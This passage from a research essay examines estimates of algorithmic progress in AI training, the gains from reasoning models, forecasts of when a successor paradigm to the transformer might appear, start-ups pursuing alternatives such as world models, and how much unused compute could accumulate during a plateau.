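| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

"Everything else" includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. That factor comes from other studies. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, which the experiments left out, could account for some of the difference.

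These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, while holding the curves to the results measured at 10¹⁶ operations, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025, put the total above 20,000. LSTMs might also scale better if people tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers. The ranking is more reliable than the total, because the same two changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation the team tried.

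### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose somebody invents a new design in year 0 and nobody ever improves it. At first it saves a factor of 10 over the old design, and the saving grows with the square root of the compute used. Developers meanwhile quadruple their compute every year.

| Year | Compute used | Compute the old design would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
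| 1 | 4 | 80 | 20 times |
| 2 | 16 | 640 | 40 times |
| 3 | 64 | 5,120 | 80 times |
| 4 | 256 | 40,960 | 160 times |

There has been only one invention, but an analyst who measures against the old design will report that efficiency doubles every year. A developer who uses one unit of compute in year 4 gets exactly the same model as one who used one unit in year 0. If compute had stopped growing in year 2, the saving would have stayed at 40.

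Transformers behave this way, though less dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues analysed a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate. The models' efficiency rises about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The researchers estimate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 made training small models, at about 10¹⁶ operations, perhaps 20 times more efficient, while computer chips improved by more than that in ten years.

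The size of a breakthrough therefore depends partly on when it arrives. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of an idea worth a factor of 3 today that might be worth 100 if discovered later, when developers had far more compute. If nobody had found the transformer until budgets reached their 2023 level, the jump would have been several hundredfold instead of about 77-fold, although developers might never have spent that much on LSTMs. Such ideas are also easy to miss early on, when their advantage is smaller. At around 10¹⁵ operations the transformer's advantage was only about sixfold, and another idea of this kind could start out worse than the method it eventually replaces.

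*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers looked for and found methods suited to big runs because their compute was growing, and that during a long compute freeze they might find methods that make better use of small runs. If so, the record from a period of rapid growth is weaker evidence of what would happen without it.

### Epoch AI's estimates and Byrnes's objections

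Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, had reached their figure of 22,000 by a different method. They collected results for 231 language models on standard collections of text and fitted a formula in which efficiency improves exponentially over time. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the rate of progress did not clearly fall after it appeared. Genewein and colleagues drew on this work when they attributed efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes.

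The formula gives every transformer the same proportional reduction in error, whatever its size. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, much of that growth will look like an effect of the date, because later models also used more compute. Ho and colleagues tried formulas whose exponents could change, and these fitted the data almost as well. They warned that nothing in their data directly showed a gain anywhere near 22,000.

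Anson Ho (2026), the study's first author, has since accepted much of the criticism. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that nearly all existing estimates were misleading because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or from scaling up a few old ideas. Ho still guesses that the compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, once the later stages of training are counted. Models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so growing scale cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5, for instance, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause. One source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example,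 kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for 3 per cent of the compute.

Byrnes, who is interested in this history for what it might imply about takeoff after LLMs, is more sceptical. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, though he says he is far from an expert on the subject. He also separates the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, found that algorithms cut running costs about threefold a year, and Byrnes attributes most of that to distillation.

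Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that rate would compound to about a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that, because a larger number is harder to coordinate, the share of their computing power it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60 per cent, the company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at full value would be counting the same improvement twice.

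Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to Karpathy, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73. That is a factor of about 600 in seven years, which means that the cost halved every nine months. Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

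| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

On this account, a fivefold gain from learning algorithms, or 26 per cent a year, is enough to produce a halving time close to Epoch AI's. But only the total is based on actual costs. The last three factors are Byrnes's plausible guesses, so the calculation shows only that his view can fit the facts.

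In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach broke down the cost reduction in an earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 10 and better use of data for about 3, leaving a little over 2 for software that uses the chips more fully. If hardware also reduced nanochat's cost by a factor of 10, everything else contributed a factor of 60 instead of 100.

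Direct measurements support Byrnes on the importance of data, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newest design and data together reduced it by a factor of about 15, much less than the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering may help large models less, and that better designs have mattered most by making very large runs possible.

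Critics think Byrnes and Gundlach have missed too many innovations. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment written mostly by Claude on Byrnes's post, counts more than 40, against the six that Gundlach and colleagues tested. It credits one newer optimiser, Muon, with a factor of about 2. A reply on behalf of the paper points out that the paper's coverage stops in 2023 and that Muon and reinforcement learning came later. Gundlach has since found signs of omissions within the period covered. Data from a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible imply a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the paper's method predicts 2.85-fold.

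The advantage of mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale. Forethought cites two studies that put it at 7 and 20 times in large runs, well above the fixed factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports other transformer changes that yield larger savings as compute increases. Both findings strengthen the case that scale matters, but they weaken the claim that only two ideas have benefits that grow with it.

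The estimates of yearly progress differ partly because they measure different things. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3 times |
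| Gundlach | Small models, with data and size fixed | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models, designs and data together | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large models compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Amodei | Improvements inside AI companies | 4 times |
| Anson Ho | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 times |
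| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level | 60 times |

Nobody has yet compared old and new methods at something like the scale of today's largest models, with data and reinforcement learning included. Until somebody does, the share of recent progress that would survive a halt in compute growth remains uncertain. The earlier calculation that effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year if hardware spending levelled off assumed that efficiency would keep tripling annually. If efficiency grew only 1.6-fold a year, as in Gundlach's contest data, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about eight years instead of 4.6. Reinforcement learning could make up the difference, but researchers know least about how fast it is improving.

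### The slowdown of 2024 and reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. In November The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Anyone who thought of LLMs purely as text predictors could reasonably have concluded that the plateau had begun. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* presumes that R1 cost a fraction as much to develop.

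The remedy had been public for two months when the press reports appeared, so measured from those reports there was no gap. Measuring from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a gap of 18 months, the longest it can have been if gains from pretraining began to fade only after GPT-4. Models kept improving throughout that period. Outsiders do not know when the companies first noticed the problem.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the gain from reasoning training. It used earlier GPT models to work out how test scores rise with pretraining compute, then calculated how much more GPT-4o, probably o1's predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central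 value of about 10. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues give for effective compute, a factor of 10 is about one year's progress. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used.

About half of the gain came from letting the models think for longer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it did this. Developers had moved part of the cost from training a model to using it. The gain was large on competition mathematics but close to zero on about a tenth of the tests, and reasoning models were hardly better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

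The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning may not mean much for the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI notes that text is too scarce for a developer to have achieved the same improvement with a vastly larger pretraining run. Where that is true, reasoning is better described as a new ability than as a way to save compute.

Whether o1 ended a plateau or extended the old approach depends on what had plateaued. The claim that larger pretraining runs alone would bring smaller and smaller gains may well have been correct, in which case reasoning models were the breakthrough that made it matter less. A broader claim that LLMs had stopped improving would have been false even when the newspapers printed it. Reasoning models kept the transformer and ordinary pretraining, and added what The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes as an extra phase of training,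 so they were not a paradigm shift by the standard that Genewein and colleagues use.

Pretraining also made the gains from reinforcement learning possible. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model always fails. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that the method began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Forethought adds that small models trained this way level off far below large ones. Years of pretraining had therefore made LLMs good enough that an addition that took fairly little compute could produce a large gain. A new paradigm that could not start from pretrained models would lack this advantage.

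## How soon a new paradigm might be found

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates when a new AI paradigm might be found using only the ages of earlier ideas. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so he expects something equally revolutionary in about nine more years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance on that scale in about 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance within five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility that it arrives by the early 2030s.

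### Hazard rates and Alexander's rule

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant at λ per year, the chance that the event has not happened after *t* years is e^(−λt). At 10 per cent a year, the chance of no new paradigm is 61 per cent after five years and 37 per cent after ten, and the median wait is 6.9 years. For someone who knows the rate, the median wait from today is the same whether the current paradigm arrived one year ago or fifty years ago.

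Nobody knows the rate, but the age of the current paradigm is evidence about it. Suppose that rates of 5, 10 and 30 per cent a year seem equally likely at first. The chance of going nine years without a successor is 64 per cent at the lowest rate and 7 per cent at the highest. After those nine years, the probabilities of the three rates are 57, 37 and 6 per cent, and the average rate has fallen from 15 to about 8 per cent. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why things that have lasted a long time can be expected to last longer. Even if they aren't becoming more robust, their survival is evidence that they were probably robust all along.

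Alexander's rule follows if every positive rate is equally likely at the start. After *a* years without a successor, the probability density of λ is a·e^(−λa). Averaging over it gives the chance that no successor appears for another *t* years:

∫ a·e^(−λa) · e^(−λt) dλ = a / (a + t)

This equals one half when *t* is *a*, so the median wait is the paradigm's current age. It equals three quarters when *t* is *a*/3, so the 25th percentile is a third of that age. The median and 25th percentile are 9 and 3 years for the transformer, and 16 and about 5 years for deep learning.

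The formula also gives a 10 per cent chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear for another 81 years.

### Which past ideas to count

Alexander lists six landmarks in the development of modern LLMs but uses only two of them in his forecast. The six are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

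Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula that can use more. If *S* events have happened in the *T* years since the first of them, counting that first one, the chance of no further event for *t* years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). With a single event this reduces to Alexander's rule. Applying it to his list in 2026, with the first neural networks dated to 1957, gives these waits:

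| Ideas counted | Median wait | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron only | 59 years | 20 years |
| Deep learning only | 16 years | 5.3 years |
| Transformer only | 9 years | 3 years |
| Chatbots only | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Reasoning models only | 2 years | 8 months |
| Deep learning and transformer | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| All four since 2010 | 3 years | 1.2 years |
| All six | 8.5 years | 3.4 years |

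The medians range from 2 to 59 years because the rows are forecasts of different things. Reasoning training was an addition to LLMs, so a two-year median wait for another idea of that size is weak evidence about when something will replace them. But if AGI only requires adding continual learning to an LLM, two years might be the more relevant figure. To use the rule, a forecaster first needs a view on how big the missing idea is.

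Counting all six ideas gives almost the same answer as counting the transformer alone, but this is probably a coincidence, because the formula assumes a constant rate and Alexander's list has two ideas in the first five decades and four in the last 16 years. A longer record would help. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of a very large earthquake in Chile before 2030 as 52 per cent using only the latest one, 62 per cent using the last three and 56 per cent using the last 14. Those 14 earthquakes are all above a fixed magnitude, which makes them much better data than six ideas chosen because they led to LLMs.

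The list also leaves out approaches that once looked promising but did not lead toward AGI, such as the hand-written rules that dominated AI in the 1970s. The next idea as important as the transformer might be another of these, or might improve AI greatly without producing AGI. If each new paradigm has an independent 50 per cent chance of being enough for AGI, the formula becomes a/(a + t/2), which doubles the median wait to 18 years and the 25th percentile to 6. Alexander's figures are for the next big paradigm, and they apply to AGI only if that paradigm is enough to produce it.

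### Is 2026 a random moment?

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same rule by a different argument. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is in the first half of that life and will last at least as long as it already has. There is a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. As Ord recounts, Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. But this is a weak test because the range is so wide. For the transformer, the range runs from 12 weeks to 351 years.

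Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's reasoning does not justify any forecast once the age is known. If every play runs for exactly ten years, someone who walks in at a random moment has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first half of the run. But if they then learn that the play has been running for nine years, they should expect it to last one more year, not nine. At that point, their forecast should depend on what they already believed about how long plays last.

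Caves also gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005, while giving each of the 30 major-league clubs an equal chance every year would have put it at 26 per cent. They won in 2005. Caves would use the rule only where there is no identifiable time scale. AI paradigms come closer to meeting that condition than baseball does, but forecasters do know something about how long research takes, and the rule doesn't use that knowledge.

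People don't ask about the next paradigm at random moments. A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that interest in when AI will arrive should be greatest shortly before it does. If the number of interested people grows exponentially, half of them live in the last doubling period before AI arrives. That would make the wait shorter than the rule implies. But the success of chatbots is enough to explain the current interest, whether or not a successor is close.

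The rule also performs badly soon after an invention. In 2018, a year after the transformer was invented, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance by 2019 and an 89 per cent chance by 2026. By Alexander's own reckoning, none has come. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the period of observation has been short. Nine years of observation is a better basis than one, but it is still short compared with the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning.

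### Counting research instead of years

Davidson (2021) tries to correct for this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asks when AGI itself will arrive, and treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial that could have produced it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating an unknown chance from repeated trials, gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

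Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same formula would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the very first year. He chooses a more plausible first-year chance by considering how often other ambitious research programmes succeed. His central value is 1 in 300, and he favours the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1/X, the chance of no AGI for another *t* years after *n* failures is:

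(X − 1 + n) / (X − 1 + n + t)

This is Alexander's rule with X − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the age. If X is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20 to 4.2 per cent. The same correction applies to the transformer. Someone who would have given its successor a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in the first year would add nine years to the transformer's age, which makes the median wait 18 years and the 25th percentile 6 years.

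Calendar years are a poor measure of research in a growing field, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent so far. A field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field completes more. The American research workforce grew by an average of 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, or about four trials a year. Davidson estimates that AI research grew by about 11 per cent a year, or ten trials.

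Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at the typical 4.3 per cent would still have a 4.2 per cent chance of success by 2036. At AI's faster rate, the 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. Adding the 299 imaginary years brings the total to about 498, so the chance is roughly 40 in 498. His exact figure is 7.9 per cent. The number of trials per year is about 2.5 times higher, but the probability only roughly doubles, because faster growth also means more past trials have failed.

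Defining trials by the compute in the largest training run gives a central estimate of 15 per cent, since compute has grown faster than the number of researchers. Davidson's overall estimate is about 8 per cent, and he considers 1 to 18 per cent plausible. He deliberately left out any judgement about how close AI is to AGI, and his estimates date from before ChatGPT. They are a starting point to combine with other evidence, and taking into account what LLMs have done since 2021 should make the probability much higher.

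Alexander argues more informally that a field attracts more researchers as it uses up its easy ideas, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. Davidson's definition of a trial has the same consequence when growth is steady, and would leave the median wait for the transformer's successor at nine years. A more optimistic assumption is that each researcher-year is equally likely to produce the successor, however many came before. The median wait is then the time it takes to double the research done since 2017. At 11 per cent annual growth, the median is 4.6 years and the 25th percentile is 1.8 years.

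Alexander expects progress to be faster than his rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually quickly and AI systems will increasingly add to their work. He therefore calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait. That claim is too strong, because a low initial chance of success, or a new paradigm that turns out not to be enough for AGI, could lengthen the wait by more than growing effort shortens it.

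### From an idea to a working system

Alexander's rule counts the transformer's nine years from the paper that introduced it, so it forecasts when the next such paper will appear, and a useful product may take longer. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a new paradigm could use the computers they already have. Byrnes (2025) argues similarly in *Foom & Doom 1* that during the five years between the first LLMs in 2018 and GPT-4, the field had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts, and that it won't need to do either again.

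This works only if compute and expertise are the bottlenecks for the new paradigm. A reader of Byrnes's post replies that the core of a modern LLM is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, but researchers still needed many years to make LLMs as good as they are. Data could also be a bottleneck. LLMs could learn from text already on the internet, while a system that learns from video of ordinary physical tasks may have to wait for people to film them. Alexander's 25th percentile for a transformer-sized advance is three years, which becomes five if development takes two years and eight if it takes five.

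The delay could also be shorter than the rule suggests, because the successor may already exist. The 2017 transformer paper was mainly about machine translation, and few of its readers could have known that it would lead to ChatGPT. Byrnes notes that deep learning was still a minor field as recently as 2012. If the key paper is already out and nobody has recognised its importance, only the development remains.

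### Would somebody have found it already?

Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, and anyone who found a much better method could become extremely rich. No one has found one, which might mean that none exists, or at least none simple enough to find soon. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano and concedes that technologies with huge potential profits rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier.

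He replies that it does sometimes happen, citing wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", a reshaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025. The statistics of cause and effect confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These cases show that simple ideas can come late, but most are weak parallels to AI, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for those ideas.

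Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argued that its proof might be elegant once found. The long wait supports his point that fame and money do not guarantee quick discoveries. An objector can reply that a proof would surely have been found if people had spent billions of dollars on the problem, as companies have on AI. Byrnes agreed that this was possible but did not accept that it was certain.

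Byrnes's best argument comes from the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly 100 million copies of a similar unit, each with about six layers of cells, which together learn almost everything from experience. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used it to invent farming, science and computers, for which life on the African savannah had not prepared them. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that matches its abilities. So the brain uses at least one powerful learning method that nobody has yet discovered.

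This is good evidence that there is something left to find, but much weaker evidence that somebody will find it soon. People have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the brain without working out its method, and they could spend decades more. The brain's advantage may also be less general than it looks. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded former Google DeepMind researcher, suggests in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, because of built-in biases. Those biases would not help an AI predict how a protein folds.

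### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

Byrnes tends to say that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050, but he adds that nobody really knows. He doubts it will take less than five years, given the state of the research and its pace so far, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks a great deal can change in five years, which was enough time to get from the first LLMs to GPT-4. He also sees no good reason to be confident that researchers will succeed before 2050, because some simple ideas have taken researchers a long time.

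Alexander's rule, applied to the transformer at the end of 2026, gives a 31 per cent chance of a successor by the end of 2030, a 42 per cent chance between then and the end of 2050, and a 27 per cent chance of a longer wait. Byrnes puts more probability on the middle period because he uses his knowledge of the research. His forecast could be better than the rule's for that reason, but outsiders cannot check the private theory behind it.

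Genewein and colleagues give no date. They think predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects is "near impossible", but warn that this is no reason to ignore the possibility. They don't apply this pessimism to continual learning, which they don't count as a paradigm shift. If continual learning is all that LLMs lack, the case for a long and unpredictable wait is much weaker.

### Who is looking in 2026

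Many of the people looking for alternatives want AI that learns from experience and needs much less of it. Transformer, an AI news publication, compares a Florida teenager, who must log 50 supervised hours behind the wheel to get a driving licence, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager would cover 1,500 miles in those 50 hours. The comparison understates the teenager's experience, which includes years of learning to see and move, but the gap is still very large.

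By mid-2026, five start-ups with different answers to this problem had raised more than $3.3 billion:

| Start-up | Approach | Money raised | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, founded by LeCun | World models that predict abstract features, not words or pixels | Over $1 billion | No plans yet for revenue |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
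| World Labs | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion | Realistic views with little underlying physics |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million | "Sort of GPT-2 equivalents", according to its chief executive |
| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | A design for a strong, light and flexible sheet |

A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, including what an agent's own actions will do. LeCun hopes that an AI with a good world model could test plans by predicting their results, and so need less trial and error. V-JEPA 2, which Meta developed along the lines he proposes, provides some early evidence for this, as it enabled a robot to move unfamiliar objects. Moving objects is still far simpler than planning a project or running a business.

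The comparison between world models and GPT-2 may be encouraging, since GPT-4 came only four years after GPT-2. But world models need far more data to make a similar leap. The best data is first-person video of everyday tasks, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

It is also unclear whether a world model has to be a separate system, since LLMs can evidently form some kind of world model themselves, though not always a sound one. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible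 routes.

David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence after leading DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning. His earlier system AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Silver wants to build general intelligence the same way. This would avoid the limits of human text, but most of life lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that chess has.

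The result from Unreasonable Labs is weak evidence for a new paradigm. The lab's system based its sheet on the structure of a butterfly's wing, but scientists had been publishing research on such designs for decades. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert.

The largest companies are also looking for a new paradigm. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates realistic environments from text, although they last only a few minutes and an agent can do little in them. Meta and Microsoft are working on models that simulate environments, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Many researchers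 are working on continual learning.

Alexander argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. In fact, they already fund some of this research, but he is probably right that they won't invest heavily in it. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning until the success of ChatGPT forced Google to catch up on LLMs. LeCun and Silver both left large companies to pursue their ideas. But each raised over $1 billion, so the search does not depend entirely on funding from the leading companies.

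If LLMs hit a ceiling, Alexander expects the companies to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have until one works. Genewein and colleagues also think paradigm shifts are likely to come in response to a ceiling. The hazard rate would then depend more on whether scaling still improves LLMs than on the transformer's age. Suppose the rate is 3 per cent a year while LLMs keep improving and 25 per cent a year once they stop. If they stop at the end of 2030, the chance of a new paradigm is 11 per cent by then and 75 per cent by the end of 2035, compared with 50 per cent under Alexander's rule. Nobody knows the real rates, and "a few months" is a guess about ideas that have not yet worked at scale.

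Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results openly. He thinks the next paradigm will need so little compute that these researchers could develop it without a large company's support. If he is right, the big companies' research budgets are a poor way to predict when it will arrive.

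## Unused computing power during a plateau

While researchers look for a new paradigm, chips may pile up. This would create an overhang, a stock of resources that a new kind of AI could use as soon as somebody invents it. If the overhang is large enough, a plateau lasting years might end in very sudden improvement, leaving people less time to react than steady progress would.

The argument for such a jump has four premises:

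- Chips keep accumulating during the plateau.
- The new paradigm can run on them.
- Its developers can get them quickly.
- Once somebody has found the new paradigm, compute is what holds it back.

If all four are true, the new paradigm starts at a scale that LLMs took years to reach.

Spare chips can also run copies of an AI that already exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses "overhang" in this sense, which doesn't require a plateau. If the hardware comes first, the first powerful system probably becomes many systems almost at once, but if the software comes first, powerful systems stay expensive and rare for a while. A reader's comment under AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train but needs only about 8 to run. By those figures, its training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies.

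### How many chips would accumulate

Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth rates of 1.5 times for compute per dollar and 2.5 times for hardware spending. At those rates, the compute bought each year grows 3.75-fold, and four more years would multiply it by 3.75⁴, or about 200. If a plateau kept spending flat, only compute per dollar would grow, and the factor would be 1.5⁴, or about 5.

The total stock of chips grows more than yearly purchases do when spending is flat, because each year's chips add to the old ones. These figures assume that purchases had been growing 3.75-fold a year before the plateau and that no chips wear out:

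| Spending over four years | Growth in yearly purchases | Growth in total stock |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 198 times | 198 times |
| Stays flat | 5.1 times | 9.9 times |
| Falls by three quarters, then stays flat | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |

So a plateau that ends the investment boom also removes most of the overhang that it would otherwise create.

Even without a plateau, a factor of 200 is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If that spending grew 2.5-fold every year, it would reach $39 trillion after four years, more than a third of current world output. Investors could pay that much only if AI were already transforming the economy. Epoch AI's growth rates are lower, at about 70 per cent a year for spending by the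 largest cloud companies and 30 per cent for the cost-effectiveness of chips. At those rates, yearly purchases of computing power would grow 24-fold in four years, or 2.9-fold if spending stayed flat.

Chips might also improve more slowly in a slump. Fortune (2025) warned that new chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and that customers outside AI have little interest in more expensive chips. If AI companies stopped buying, manufacturers would have less reason to develop the next generation.

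However, a plateau does not necessarily end the boom. If LLMs keep getting better at profitable work but still lack something AGI needs, companies will keep buying chips. This is the scenario in which the most computing power would accumulate, but it would already be in use.

### Getting hold of the chips

In the spring of 2026 there was little spare compute. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand grew roughly tenfold. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reported that rents for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, began to rise sharply.

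The market has since become harder to interpret. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Brokers also told the publication that some start-ups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to pass them on (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). But in the same month, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reported that AI was filling data centres as fast as companies could build them. A few weeks of unsold servers are weak evidence of a large idle reserve.

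Developers of a new paradigm could use chips that are not idle by outbidding the current users. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting is fast but expensive. The roughly $1 billion that LeCun's start-up has raised would cover about three and a half weeks of that rent. A company like OpenAI could move its own chips from LLMs to the new method, so the jump would probably be fastest if a large company made the discovery or bought the start-up that did.

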